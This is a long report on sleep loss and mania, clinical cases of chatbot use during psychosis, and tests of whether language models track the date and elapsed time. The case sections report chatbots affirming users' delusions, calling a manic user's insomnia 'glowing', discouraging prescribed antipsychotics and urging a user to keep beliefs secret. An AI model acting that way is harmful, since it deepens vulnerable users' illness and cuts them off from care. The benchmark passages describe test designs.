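People seem to have a better idea of their condition after one sleepless night. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, randomly assigned 182 healthy people to spend a night awake in the laboratory or to sleep normally. The next day, participants took five short phone tests at three different times and rated their performance after each test. Holding, Ingre and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, had already shown that the sleepless group did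 worse on attention, arithmetic and two kinds of memory, but not on a test of handling conflicting information.

The sleepless participants rated themselves lower than the rested group did. Only 51% of their ratings were at or above the median for all participants, compared with 68% in the rested group. They were right to be less confident as a group, but individual ratings in both groups were only slightly more accurate than guessing. Sundelin and colleagues counted a rating as correct if it put the person on the right side of the median, so guessing would be right about half the time. The sleepless group was right 55% of the time and the rested group 59%, so sleep loss made little difference to accuracy.

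Drivers may judge their own impairment better, perhaps because driving is familiar and gives them constant feedback. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, 30 sleep-deprived drivers' reports of their impairment correlated with their measured impairment. Sundelin and colleagues note that researchers know less about whether people who notice they are impaired act on it, for example by not driving.

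Sundelin and colleagues summarise a study by Boardman and colleagues that compared the effects of one sleepless night and three short nights on the same task. People were less aware of their own errors after the short nights, but not after the sleepless one. If this holds generally, an assistant has more reason to trust a user who says "I'm too tired to think" after one night awake than one who says "I'm used to it" after two weeks of short nights.

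### Feeling rested on very little sleep

All of these experiments used healthy people, who get at least some warning from feeling tired. During mania, people may sleep very little without feeling tired. Clinicians call this a reduced need for sleep, as opposed to insomnia, in which a person wants to sleep but can't.

In *A Retrospective Examination of Sleep Disturbance across the Course of Bipolar Disorder*, patients reported a reduced need for sleep mainly during mood episodes, but insomnia more often between episodes. Feeling rested after a very short night is therefore a more specific sign of an episode than the short night itself.

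It would be unusual for a healthy person to feel wonderful after two nights without sleep. Reeve, Sheaves and Freeman (2015), in *The role of sleep dysfunction in the occurrence of delusions and hallucinations*, describe an experiment in which 25 healthy volunteers stayed awake for 56 hours. The volunteers' scores for anxiety, depression and paranoia rose, but their scores for manic symptoms did not. One small experiment can't show how rarely healthy people feel wonderful after losing that much sleep.

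People who see no problem with their sleep may still give a useful answer about how many hours they slept. In *Mood, activity, and sleep measured via daily smartphone-based self-monitoring*, a study that included young people with newly diagnosed bipolar disorder, participants reported about 30 minutes less sleep for each extra point on the sleep item of a clinician-rated mania scale. Both measures depend partly on what the patient says, so the link between them doesn't prove that the reports were accurate. Still, an assistant would probably learn more by asking "When did you fall asleep, and when did you wake up?" than by asking "Did you sleep well?", since someone in mania could honestly answer yes to the second question.

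### Sleep loss before mania

Sleep loss can also cause mania or be an early sign of it, so reported sleep would be useful for more than deciding whether to drive. The largest study of sleep loss as a trigger, by Lewis and colleagues in 2017, used interviews with 3,140 people with bipolar disorder in a UK research network. One in five said that sleep loss had at some time triggered an episode of mania or hypomania. This included about 25% of people with bipolar I disorder, which involves full mania, and 11% of those with bipolar II, which involves only hypomania. Sleep loss was the most common of the five triggers the interviewers asked about, ahead of alcohol at 7%.

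These people were looking back, sometimes over many years, and may have mistaken the first symptom of an episode for its cause. Some more direct evidence that sleep loss can be a cause comes from patients with bipolar depression, whom doctors sometimes keep awake as a treatment. *Sleep and psychiatric disorders*, a 2025 review, reports that 5–10% of them switch into mania or hypomania, so most do not, even though they have the disorder.

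Reported sleep has been a poor predictor of mania in studies that follow patients over time. Lewis, Tilling and colleagues (2023), in *The dynamic interplay between sleep and mood*, analysed weekly questionnaires from 649 members of the same UK network over 21 months. On average, a week of worse insomnia predicted almost no increase in manic symptoms the following week (standardised effect 0.007, with an interval that included zero). The link was stronger in people with bipolar I. However, the questions covered trouble falling asleep, trouble staying asleep, and waking too early. Someone who happily slept for three hours might have reported none of these, so the study could have missed the sleep change that matters most in mania.

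*Can Sleep Parameters Predict Upcoming Mood Episodes in Bipolar Disorder?* (Ulrichsen, Mühlbauer and colleagues, 2025) followed 29 patients for a year. Each evening the patients recorded which hours they had spent asleep, and every two weeks psychologists interviewed them to date any new episode. In the week before mania or hypomania began, patients reported an average of 7.5 hours of sleep a night, compared with 7.9 hours when they were well. The difference was too small to give a reliable warning. More than two weeks into an episode, they still reported seven hours. The researchers had too few episodes to analyse mania separately from hypomania, which may have hidden a larger drop in reported sleep with mania.

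### Forecasts from wristbands and phones

Researchers have had more success with wearable sensors. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study by Lim and colleagues of 111 patients who wore a wristband. A computer model used 36 measures of their sleep and daily rhythm to predict whether they would be in an episode the next day. It scored 0.98 for mania, 0.95 for hypomania and 0.80 for depression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.98 means the model would give a randomly chosen manic day a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-manic day 98% of the time.

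Despite the 98% figure, most of its warnings could be wrong. Suppose a forecast catches 95% of manic days and gives a false alarm on 5% of other days. If one day in a hundred is manic, 10,000 days would produce 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones. A next-day forecast may also succeed partly by recognising an episode that has already started. Some studies have found earlier signs. In the same review, Ortiz and colleagues detected changes in sleep within the night a median of three days before hypomania. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* describes a study by Jakobsen and colleagues in which wrist movement changed about 16 days before.

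Observational studies of such forecasts report more than 95% accuracy, but every randomised trial using phone or sensor data to predict and prevent bipolar episodes has failed, according to *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life*, published in November 2026. One problem is that the observational studies most often lasted 12 weeks, which is too short to see many new episodes begin.

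#### Why chat timestamps are not enough

A chat's timestamps show only when someone writes, whereas a wristband records all day and night. Suppose a user sends their last message at 23:00 and their next at 08:00. A wristband could show whether they fell asleep at 23:30 or at 04:00, but the chat record would be the same either way. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the most useful measures were shifts in the daily rhythm, earlier for mania and later for depression. Detecting such a shift requires sleep and waking times from many days, including days when the person has no reason to open a chat.

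The people in these studies had also been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Most users of a general assistant have not, so manic days would be rarer among them and a larger share of warnings would be false. The wristband model's accuracy therefore does not indicate how well a model could detect mania from message times.

If a user writes at 04:00 every night for a week, they are either sleeping at unusual hours or sleeping very little. The assistant would have to ask which, because a night-shift worker and someone in the early stages of mania could send messages at the same times.

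### "I slept fine", "I haven't slept for two days" and silence

If a user says "I slept fine" and the record does not contradict them, an assistant can reasonably believe that they slept, but not that they slept eight hours. In the example, the record leaves room for at most about three hours of sleep that evening, though the user may mean the night before. The assistant could mention the messages it received overnight and ask when the user last slept and for how long. If the user says they slept three hours and feel better than ever, the assistant should not treat feeling good as evidence that they are safe to drive, nor should it conclude that they are manic.

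A user who says "I haven't slept for two days" may have slept more than they realise, especially if they have insomnia or low mood. But a few unnoticed hours would still leave them badly short of sleep, so the assistant should advise them not to drive, and it doesn't need to establish the exact number of hours first. It should also ask whether they feel tired, because an exhausted user who can't sleep needs different help from one who feels no need to. Feeling no need for sleep is a stronger reason to suggest contacting a doctor promptly, particularly if the user has had mania before.

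When a user says nothing about sleep, the assistant can use the record only to rule out times when the user could have been asleep. Most requests do not depend on sleep, so the assistant usually has no reason to guess how much the user got. If the user asks for directions for a two-hour drive at dawn, however, the assistant should ask whether they have slept before giving the route.

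## Clinical case reports of chatbot use during sleep loss and mania

The user with the funding application is invented, but since 2025 doctors have described several real patients who used a chatbot heavily before or during a psychiatric emergency. All of them had delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite contrary evidence. Delusions are a main feature of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can occur in severe mania. Some patients had barely slept. The cases give some idea of what a record of message times would have contained, what patients told the chatbot about their sleep, and whether either could have changed its replies.

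### A second night without sleep

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She took an antidepressant, and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. She asked it everyday questions, and also whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

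She stayed up another night with the chatbot. It warned her that it could not replace her brother, but it also listed traces of him online and described "digital resurrection tools" as an emerging technology. As she became more convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy but "at the edge of something". Several hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated, spoke fast and believed that she could communicate with her brother.

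Timestamps would have shown her writing during the night, but not the sleep she had lost before her first message. The amount she had lost is also unclear. A "36-hour sleep deficit" could mean 36 hours awake, or 36 hours less sleep than she needed, which is more than four nights' worth. UCSF, the university where Pierre and colleagues work, describes "several sleepless days". They do not report whether she told ChatGPT about her lost sleep. An assistant with only the timestamps could have taken her for someone having one late night.

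If an assistant had asked when she last slept, she might have answered frankly. Mentioning the time would probably not have ended the conversation, because she was pressing ChatGPT for information about her brother and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy", and she grew more convinced even though it warned her that it could not replace him. Her answer about sleep could have made more difference to the assistant's replies, since an assistant has good reason not to reassure a user that she isn't crazy once she has said that she missed two nights of sleep and is looking for her dead brother.

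After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic drug and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and the hospital readmitted her. An assistant would have had to learn about the poor sleep from her, because timestamps are especially unreliable during travel, when a long gap between messages may be a flight and the time zone may be out of date.

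### Five hours' sleep in six nights

The next patient did tell the chatbot that he couldn't sleep. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He became euphoric and believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

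He gave his doctors the transcript of a long conversation with GPT-4o, which began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. When he mentioned his insomnia, it replied, "You're not broken. You're just glowing from the inside out." Elsewhere it advised him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but most of its replies supported his beliefs. When he asked what mania was, it answered that people with mania usually lose insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed.

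The chatbot therefore had the most important fact but made little use of it. A better record of time might still have helped, because "insomnia" can mean anything from one restless night to a week with almost no sleep. An assistant could have asked how many hours he had slept since the event and checked his answer against the message times. But his answer would have been useful only if it changed the reply. After he recovered, the man gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

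Reminding him of the date probably would not have helped, since the doctors found no disorientation or confusion. He had limited insight into his state but recognised that he had insomnia. An assistant could approach such a user by raising the insomnia. He might have agreed to see a doctor about a week of hardly sleeping even if he rejected any suggestion that he was manic. His case also shows that a complaint of insomnia does not rule out mania, even though many manic people feel no need for sleep.

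### Eight hours' sleep a night

A Danish man in his twenties became severely manic without losing much sleep. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. About three months before he went to hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He began using it much more intensely. Over about four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them secret from people who did not understand him.

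His family noticed a change eight weeks before his admission, on a trip when he was elated, talked a lot and slept less than usual. But his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night over the whole period. The watch may have overestimated his sleep, but he also slept about eight hours a night in the psychiatric ward. If an assistant had asked about his sleep, he could truthfully have given a reassuring answer, even though there were warning signs in what he wrote.

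A record covering several weeks could have shown his use increasing, even if no single session stood out. His psychiatrists describe the use as intense but do not give hours or times of day, so it is unclear how obvious the increase would have been. He was also writing his master's thesis, which could easily have explained an increase.

The man later told his doctors that he had still been psychotic when he left the ward, but had known what to say to get out. Users could hide their condition from an assistant in the same way, and some will say they slept if they learn that admitting to a sleepless night ends the conversation.

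*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient with psychosis who spent several hours a day with a chatbot, which encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. He used it mostly in the evenings, when many healthy people use one, so the time of day would have been just as uninformative in his case. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas advise clinicians to ask such patients about secrecy, reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and daily hours of use, which is the only one of the three that timestamps could help measure.

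### Sleep loss that relatives noticed

In two further cases, relatives told doctors about the patient's sleep or chatbot use. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who did freelance work with AI and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. He called the police from a hotel because he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him over this work. His father told the doctors that his son had slept very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI. The man was also using cannabis and testosterone.

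Caldwell and Ho do not describe a chat log, so nobody can tell whether the man mentioned his sleep to a chatbot. Timestamps from several days might have shown his working day getting longer, but a freelancer with a deadline could leave the same record. If he used more than one AI tool, each would have held only part of the record. An assistant could have asked whether he was sleeping less because of the work, though he might not have seen this as a problem.

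*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports a case in which the time of day would have been more informative. Parents brought their 13-year-old daughter to hospital after a week in which she had not slept at all, had been intermittently confused and had behaved strangely. She had delusions of grandeur and heard voices. After taking away her phone, her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. Some of its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it.

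A 13-year-old who spends five hours of the night on a chatbot is losing sleep whatever her mental state, so an assistant that had access to her age would have had good reason to mention the time without first detecting mania. Aquilina does not report what she told the chatbot about her sleep.

She is the only one of these patients whose doctor reported confusion, and Aquilina does not say whether she knew the date. She also had a slight fever, probably from a virus. None of the cases clearly shows a patient who lost track of the time and could have been corrected by a clock.

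### What larger collections of chats show

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who developed delusions while using chatbots and reported psychological harm. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067.

These figures do not show how long sessions lasted. A conversation of 5,067 messages might have taken a few sleepless days or several months, and one night's session might be spread over ten short conversations. Eleven of the logs, with about 94% of the messages, had timestamps, which Moore and colleagues used to calculate how many days each log covered. The largest log had 121,415 messages over 583 days, an average of about 208 a day from the user and chatbot combined, though the user could have chatted almost continuously for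 a few of those weeks. The timestamps could also show how long people went without a break and how often they wrote at night, but the analysis measures length in messages.

Moore and colleagues found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who were already attached to the chatbot may both have written such messages and stayed longer. But if the chatbot's own messages keep people talking, a break reminder will have to counteract that effect.

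Long conversations may also make a model's replies worse. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people to test how models respond partway through such conversations. Models showed several harmful behaviours more often when they were given more of the earlier conversation. Newer models were not consistently better, so the 26-year-old woman's impression of GPT-5 may not apply to later models. A long session may therefore be a reason for an assistant to check its own replies as well as the user's state, although a session can last many hours and contain little text.

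The largest set of personal accounts comes from a survey by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report harm from chatbots. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 responses from people affected and others who knew them, mostly relatives and partners. They defined intensive use as use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions lasting at least eight hours or overnight.

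| Feature of the account | Reports by the people affected (95) | Reports by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive use | 15% | 31% |
| Loss of sleep | 19% | 12% |
| Mania | 5% | 12% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |

The people affected reported only one of these four features, sleep loss, more often than others did. This fits the case of the man who complained of insomnia but did not think he was manic, and suggests that asking about sleep may get a more useful answer than asking about mania. However, the two groups were mostly describing different people, and relatives may have written about more severe cases. The form for relatives also had no question about sleep or hours of use, so the percentages measure only how often people raised these subjects themselves.

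Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people with similar experiences for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. The interviewees described disruptions that included sleep deprivation, and many had started with practical tasks. An assistant may therefore be unable to tell from the first request in a conversation what will follow.

### How common such cases are

Doctors publish cases that are unusual or alarming, and people contact a support group because something went wrong. Neither source shows how many people use a chatbot all night and are fine the next day, so neither can show how long a session must last, or how little a user must sleep, before the risk of psychosis or mania is high enough to justify a warning.

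For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched Danish psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, they found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of them, including 11 whose delusions got worse. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that the search covered nearly 54,000 records and also found 32 cases in which chatbot use seemed constructive.

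The count of 38 is probably too low, because a search can find only what clinicians wrote down. The Danish man mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but the staff did not ask further. His psychiatrist learned how much it had contributed to his delusions only after reading the log several months later. However, a note that a patient used a chatbot and got worse does not show that the chatbot was responsible.

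### Whether the chatbot caused the illness

Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who described the 26-year-old woman, outlines three possible links between heavy chatbot use and mental illness in UCSF's article. The chatbot use may be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It may cause psychosis in someone who would not otherwise have had it. Or it may make an illness start sooner or get worse in someone already susceptible.

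Pierre and colleagues write that if chatbots only reinforce or worsen existing delusions, their role might be "more coincidental than causal". The woman's relapse supports this view, because her delusions returned largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. She had several other risk factors, including depression, a stimulant prescription, lost sleep and a tendency towards magical thinking. People have long built delusions around the technology of their time. As *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out, earlier patients believed that radio or television was sending them messages, though a chatbot's fluent answers can seem more personal.

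But a radio does not adapt its broadcast to the listener's delusion. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the woman's first chat log that ChatGPT had clearly played a part in forming her beliefs. Its role also seems more than coincidental if it made an existing delusion worse, since a patient may then become more ill than they would have been without it.

The Danish man's psychiatrists make a stronger causal claim. They agree with him that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, though they acknowledge that nobody can know this. He had no earlier illness, drug use or marked sleep loss that could explain the episode, but he was under great strain, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in his family. Having no history of mania is also weak evidence of an outside cause, because everyone with bipolar disorder has a first episode.

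Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause of their patient's mania and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The chat logs do show a chatbot affirming delusions while patients were becoming ill, but studies with a comparison group are needed to determine whether those patients would have been less ill without it. Østergaard, who co-wrote the Danish records study, thinks enough is known to urge caution in the meantime. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he calls chatbot use risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

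#### Which came first

Sleep loss can trigger mania, but it can also be an early symptom, and the order of events differs between cases. The 26-year-old woman had lost sleep before she opened ChatGPT, and lost another night while using it. The 41-year-old man's father blamed his son's lack of sleep on long hours with AI. Caldwell and Ho suggest a feedback loop in which work with AI reduced his sleep and made his symptoms worse. But early psychosis or drugs could have caused both the work and the sleeplessness. The girl's chat log went back three months and her total insomnia lasted a week, but Aquilina does not say when the five-hour nights began.

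A chatbot might harm a user's sleep even if it never affirms a delusion. The Society of Digital Psychiatry's *SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use* makes this argument with an invented patient, a man with bipolar disorder who works on a book with a chatbot every night and sleeps two or three hours. The chatbot is available at three in the morning, when friends are asleep, and sleep is especially important for people with his condition. If this is right, stopping a model from flattering users would not remove the whole risk.

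UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study comparing the chat logs of patients with mental illness with their treatment records. If the logs include message times, the researchers could check whether patients began writing through the night before or after their beliefs changed.

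## Tests of whether models know the date and register elapsed time

Timestamps would have shown that some of the patients in these case reports were writing to a chatbot through the night, but this would have helped only if the model had used them, and models often do not. Researchers have tested whether models know what year it is, whether they notice how long a user has been away, and whether they can keep to a deadline. Most of the tasks are ordinary, such as checking a train delay or negotiating a job offer, so they measure how a model uses information about time, not how it treats someone who is unwell.

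### The year a model assumes

A model with no date in its input has to estimate the year from its training data, which stops at the cutoff, so the estimate is usually too early. For example, if the data ends in December 2023 and someone uses the model in June 2025, an estimate based on the last date in the data is a year and a half behind.

The last months before the cutoff are also likely to have thin coverage. People keep writing about events for years, so a company that collects its data in December gets only the first few weeks of writing about November. The imbalance between years can be large. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared in the phrase "In [year]" in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data runs to the end of 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

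A model's knowledge can centre on a date well before its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and checked which version each model predicted best. The training data of one open model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted the versions from around 2019. The researchers found that web crawls from a given year contain many older pages, and that the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions of an article pile up. The models in this study are now several generations old.

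Models learn to name a particular year late in training, and the year they give by default depends heavily on the years in the example conversations they are trained on. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the smallest OLMo 2 model for the current year in ten different ways. Before the model was trained on example conversations, its answers had a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the conversations, the model answered 2223.

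#### Telling the model the date

An operator can correct the year a model states by putting the date in the system prompt, but other behavior that depends on the date, such as verb tense, may not change. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested every year from 1900 to 2250 in the line "The current year is [year]". A small OLMo 2 model that had seen such lines in training stated the given year 94.6% of the time. The researchers also inferred a year from the model's verb tenses, based on whether it continued "In 2019 there" with "was" or "is", and this matched the given year only 1.7% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open model, stated every year correctly, and its verb tenses matched for 53% of them.

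Most of these target years are far from the present, so the low rates do not show how a model would handle a date one or two years after its cutoff, the usual case. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models probably have. A wrong verb tense does little harm by itself. Still, the result shows that a model can correctly repeat the date from its system prompt while the rest of its reply reflects an older one.

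Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found a similar problem in answers that people might rely on. Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025, so many addresses changed province. At least 20 of the 67 models they tested knew about the reform. But when a question about an old address included no date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. When the question included a date after the reform, this rose to as much as 100%.

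Phan and Nguyen also found that, for most models, a date in the question worked better than the same date in the system prompt. In a follow-up test, they put that day's date in the system prompt of 12 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and ten still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. With reasoning switched on and an "as of" date at the start of the question, seven out of eight models never did so. Those two results differ in both reasoning and position, so position alone may not explain the gap. The follow-up used only 80 addresses and ran each test once.

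This is a reason to give an assistant the time, such as 05:40 on Wednesday, next to the user's message as well as at the top of the conversation. The evidence is only indirect, because recalling the right province is a different task from noticing that it is nearly dawn.

### Dated facts, outdated text and impossible dates

An assistant that knows today's date must also recognise when a piece of text belongs to another time. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts that change, such as who leads a country or which club an athlete plays for. Fifteen models answered questions about particular dates, and only exact matches with the expected answer counted as correct. GPT-4o did best overall, answering 72% of questions correctly when they named a single day and 76% when they named a period, such as a chief executive's years in office.

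The researchers then added a true but irrelevant paragraph from another time. For example, a model might have to name the US president on 11 July 2007 after reading about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. GPT-4o scored 57% on such questions. Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, scored 10% and gave the answer from the paragraph in 78% of cases. When the questions were about the present and the paragraphs were outdated, GPT-4o scored 62% and Phi-4 scored 43%.

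When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates in the paragraph, GPT-4o's score on questions about the past fell from 57% to 46%, and the share of answers it took from the paragraph rose from 15% to 40%. This supports showing a model the date of each statement in a long conversation. If a user wrote "I slept well last night" on Monday, an assistant that rereads the message on Wednesday needs to know which night the user meant. But even with dates in the paragraph, the best model on these questions, Llama 3.1 70B, got nearly four in ten wrong.

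Another part of the benchmark uses questions that have no answer for the date given, such as who the US president was in 1712 or will be in 2050. The correct response is "Unknown". GPT-4o gave it for 98% of the impossible past dates and 99% of the future ones. Other models were much less consistent. Phi-4 rejected 96% of the future dates but only 22% of the past ones, while Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, rejected 62% of the past dates and 2% of the future ones. Rejecting future dates is useful only if the model has the correct current date. Otherwise it could treat a correct timestamp as an error because it is later than anything in the training data.

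GPT-4o's weakest result in *EvolveBench* was on date arithmetic. One question gives George W. Bush as president on 11 July 2007 and asks who held the office 2,130 days later. The model has to add the days, reach May 2013 and recall that Barack Obama was then president. GPT-4o answered 45% of questions of this type correctly. Its published average of 79.4 excludes this task and would fall to 75.9 if it were included. The 45% score is weak evidence about whether a current model can calculate the length of a session, because subtracting 10:40 on Tuesday from 05:40 on Wednesday is much easier and all the models tested have since been superseded.

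Models have also been poor at dating events from memory. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) tested them on more than 8,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, putting different dates in front of each headline and checking which date the model gave the highest probability. The best open model tested, Google's Gemma 2 27B, chose the right year for 55% of the headlines and the exact day for 2%. These models are also out of date, but the result is a reason not to let an assistant infer the day from news a user mentions.

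### Noticing how long the user was away

In the largest test of elapsed time described here, Cheng and colleagues measured whether a model looks something up again only when enough time has passed. Suppose an assistant checks a train's delay and the user later asks whether they will make their connection. The assistant can rely on the first result if three seconds have passed, but it should check again if three hours have.

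The researchers built a dataset called TicToc from 76 scenarios of this kind. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and after filtering them by machine and by hand the researchers had 1,864. They made three copies of each, identical except for the gap before the user's last message. The average gaps depended on how fast the information changes:

| Type of information | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
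|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly, such as baggage rules (29 scenarios) | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes at a moderate pace, such as hotel availability (25) | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Changes quickly, such as train delays (22) | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

This gave 5,592 cases. For each one, at least five people voted on whether to look the information up again or answer directly, with two intermediate options if they were unsure. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict, so ambiguous questions could not explain a model's poor results.

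#### The score

The score is the average of two rates. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the model looks something up when people thought it should. The correct-rejection rate is the share in which it answers directly when people thought a new lookup was unnecessary:

score = ½ × (hit rate + correct-rejection rate)

A model that always looks things up has a hit rate of 100% and a correct-rejection rate of 0%, so it scores 50%. A model that never looks anything up also scores 50%, and one that decides by tossing a coin scores 50% on average. A model with a hit rate of 40% and a correct-rejection rate of 80% scores 60%.

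Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, most scored close to 50% and the best just over 55%. This was unavoidable, since the three copies of a conversation look the same without times. But even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures describe the models of 2025, not the best systems of late 2026.

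#### Why timestamps helped so little

When given timestamps, most models looked things up more often, both when they needed to and when they didn't. An assistant that responded to tiredness the same way would mention sleep more often to everyone, including a nurse who had slept all day before a night shift.

Difficulty with subtraction does not explain the low scores. When the researchers stated the elapsed time directly, with a note such as "2 minutes passed", most models did no better, and the few that improved gained only one to four percentage points.

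The Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning suggests that they rarely took the time into account. Fewer than 4% of the written samples contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time, such as "hour" or "date". Turning reasoning on made little or no difference to the score. The models did look things up more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar gaps. They may have been using the number of messages as a sign that information was old.

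A general instruction to "be aware of the time elapsed" had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for different time gaps substantially improved o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models.

Further training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They required a larger margin in probability when the voters had been more decisive. If S is the average vote, from 0 for answering directly to 3 for looking it up, the required margin is |S − 1.5|, so a unanimous vote gives 1.5 and an even split gives zero. They trained five open models, each with at most eight billion parameters, on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly on these new scenarios, so the improvement cannot come from memorising the right answers.

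But TicToc tests only the final gap, which is nine minutes in the example. A model could learn to judge every such gap correctly and still fail to notice that its user has been writing since the previous morning. The votes also concern whether information such as a train time is out of date, not whether a person should be driving.

### Guessing duration from the amount of text

Without timestamps, a model might estimate elapsed time from the amount of text in a conversation. Wang and colleagues call this idea the Token-Time Hypothesis and tested it in the first of three experiments. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to write. They stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed, so the longer reply was the right answer. With no other clue, the six models were right between 67% and 92% of the time.

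The researchers then added timestamps, which now determined the right answer. In some versions, the timestamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time, so length was a misleading clue. In the hardest version, the model also saw the number of tokens in each reply, which made that clue more prominent.

| Model | No timestamps | Timestamps agree with length | Timestamps contradict length | Contradiction plus token counts |
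|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67% | 81% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 77% | 48% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 94% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84% | 97% | 83% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 92% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they relied on the timestamps almost every time. The others often went by length even though they had been given the timestamps. This is encouraging for newer assistants, many of which are reasoning models. But the question was explicitly about duration, which gave the models a clear reason to check the timestamps. In TicToc, where the user asked about something else, reasoning hardly helped.

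#### A short chat that lasts all night

Text length is a much worse guide to how long a conversation lasted than to how long a model took to write a reply.

Suppose the user and the assistant exchange 40 messages each. The user's messages average 25 words and the assistant's replies 200. To create realistic timestamps for their invented conversations, Cheng and colleagues assumed that a typical user types about 37 words a minute and reads 238, and that a model writes 40 words a second. At those speeds:

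- the user spends 27 minutes typing 1,000 words
- the assistant spends about three minutes writing 8,000 words
- the user spends 34 minutes reading them.

The total is just over an hour, so a model that judged by the amount of text would agree with the user's estimate of "an hour or two". But the same text could easily have spread over 19 hours if the user thought about the application, rewrote paragraphs and took breaks between messages. In that case, both estimates would be wrong by at least 17 hours, even though they would seem to confirm each other.

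#### When the user is in a hurry

In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the same six models 2,017 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and science. They asked each question once normally and once with an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". The models mostly wrote shorter answers when the user was in a hurry, by an average of about 11% on the easiest set of questions and 6% on the hardest. Accuracy barely changed on the easier sets and rose for most models on the hardest.

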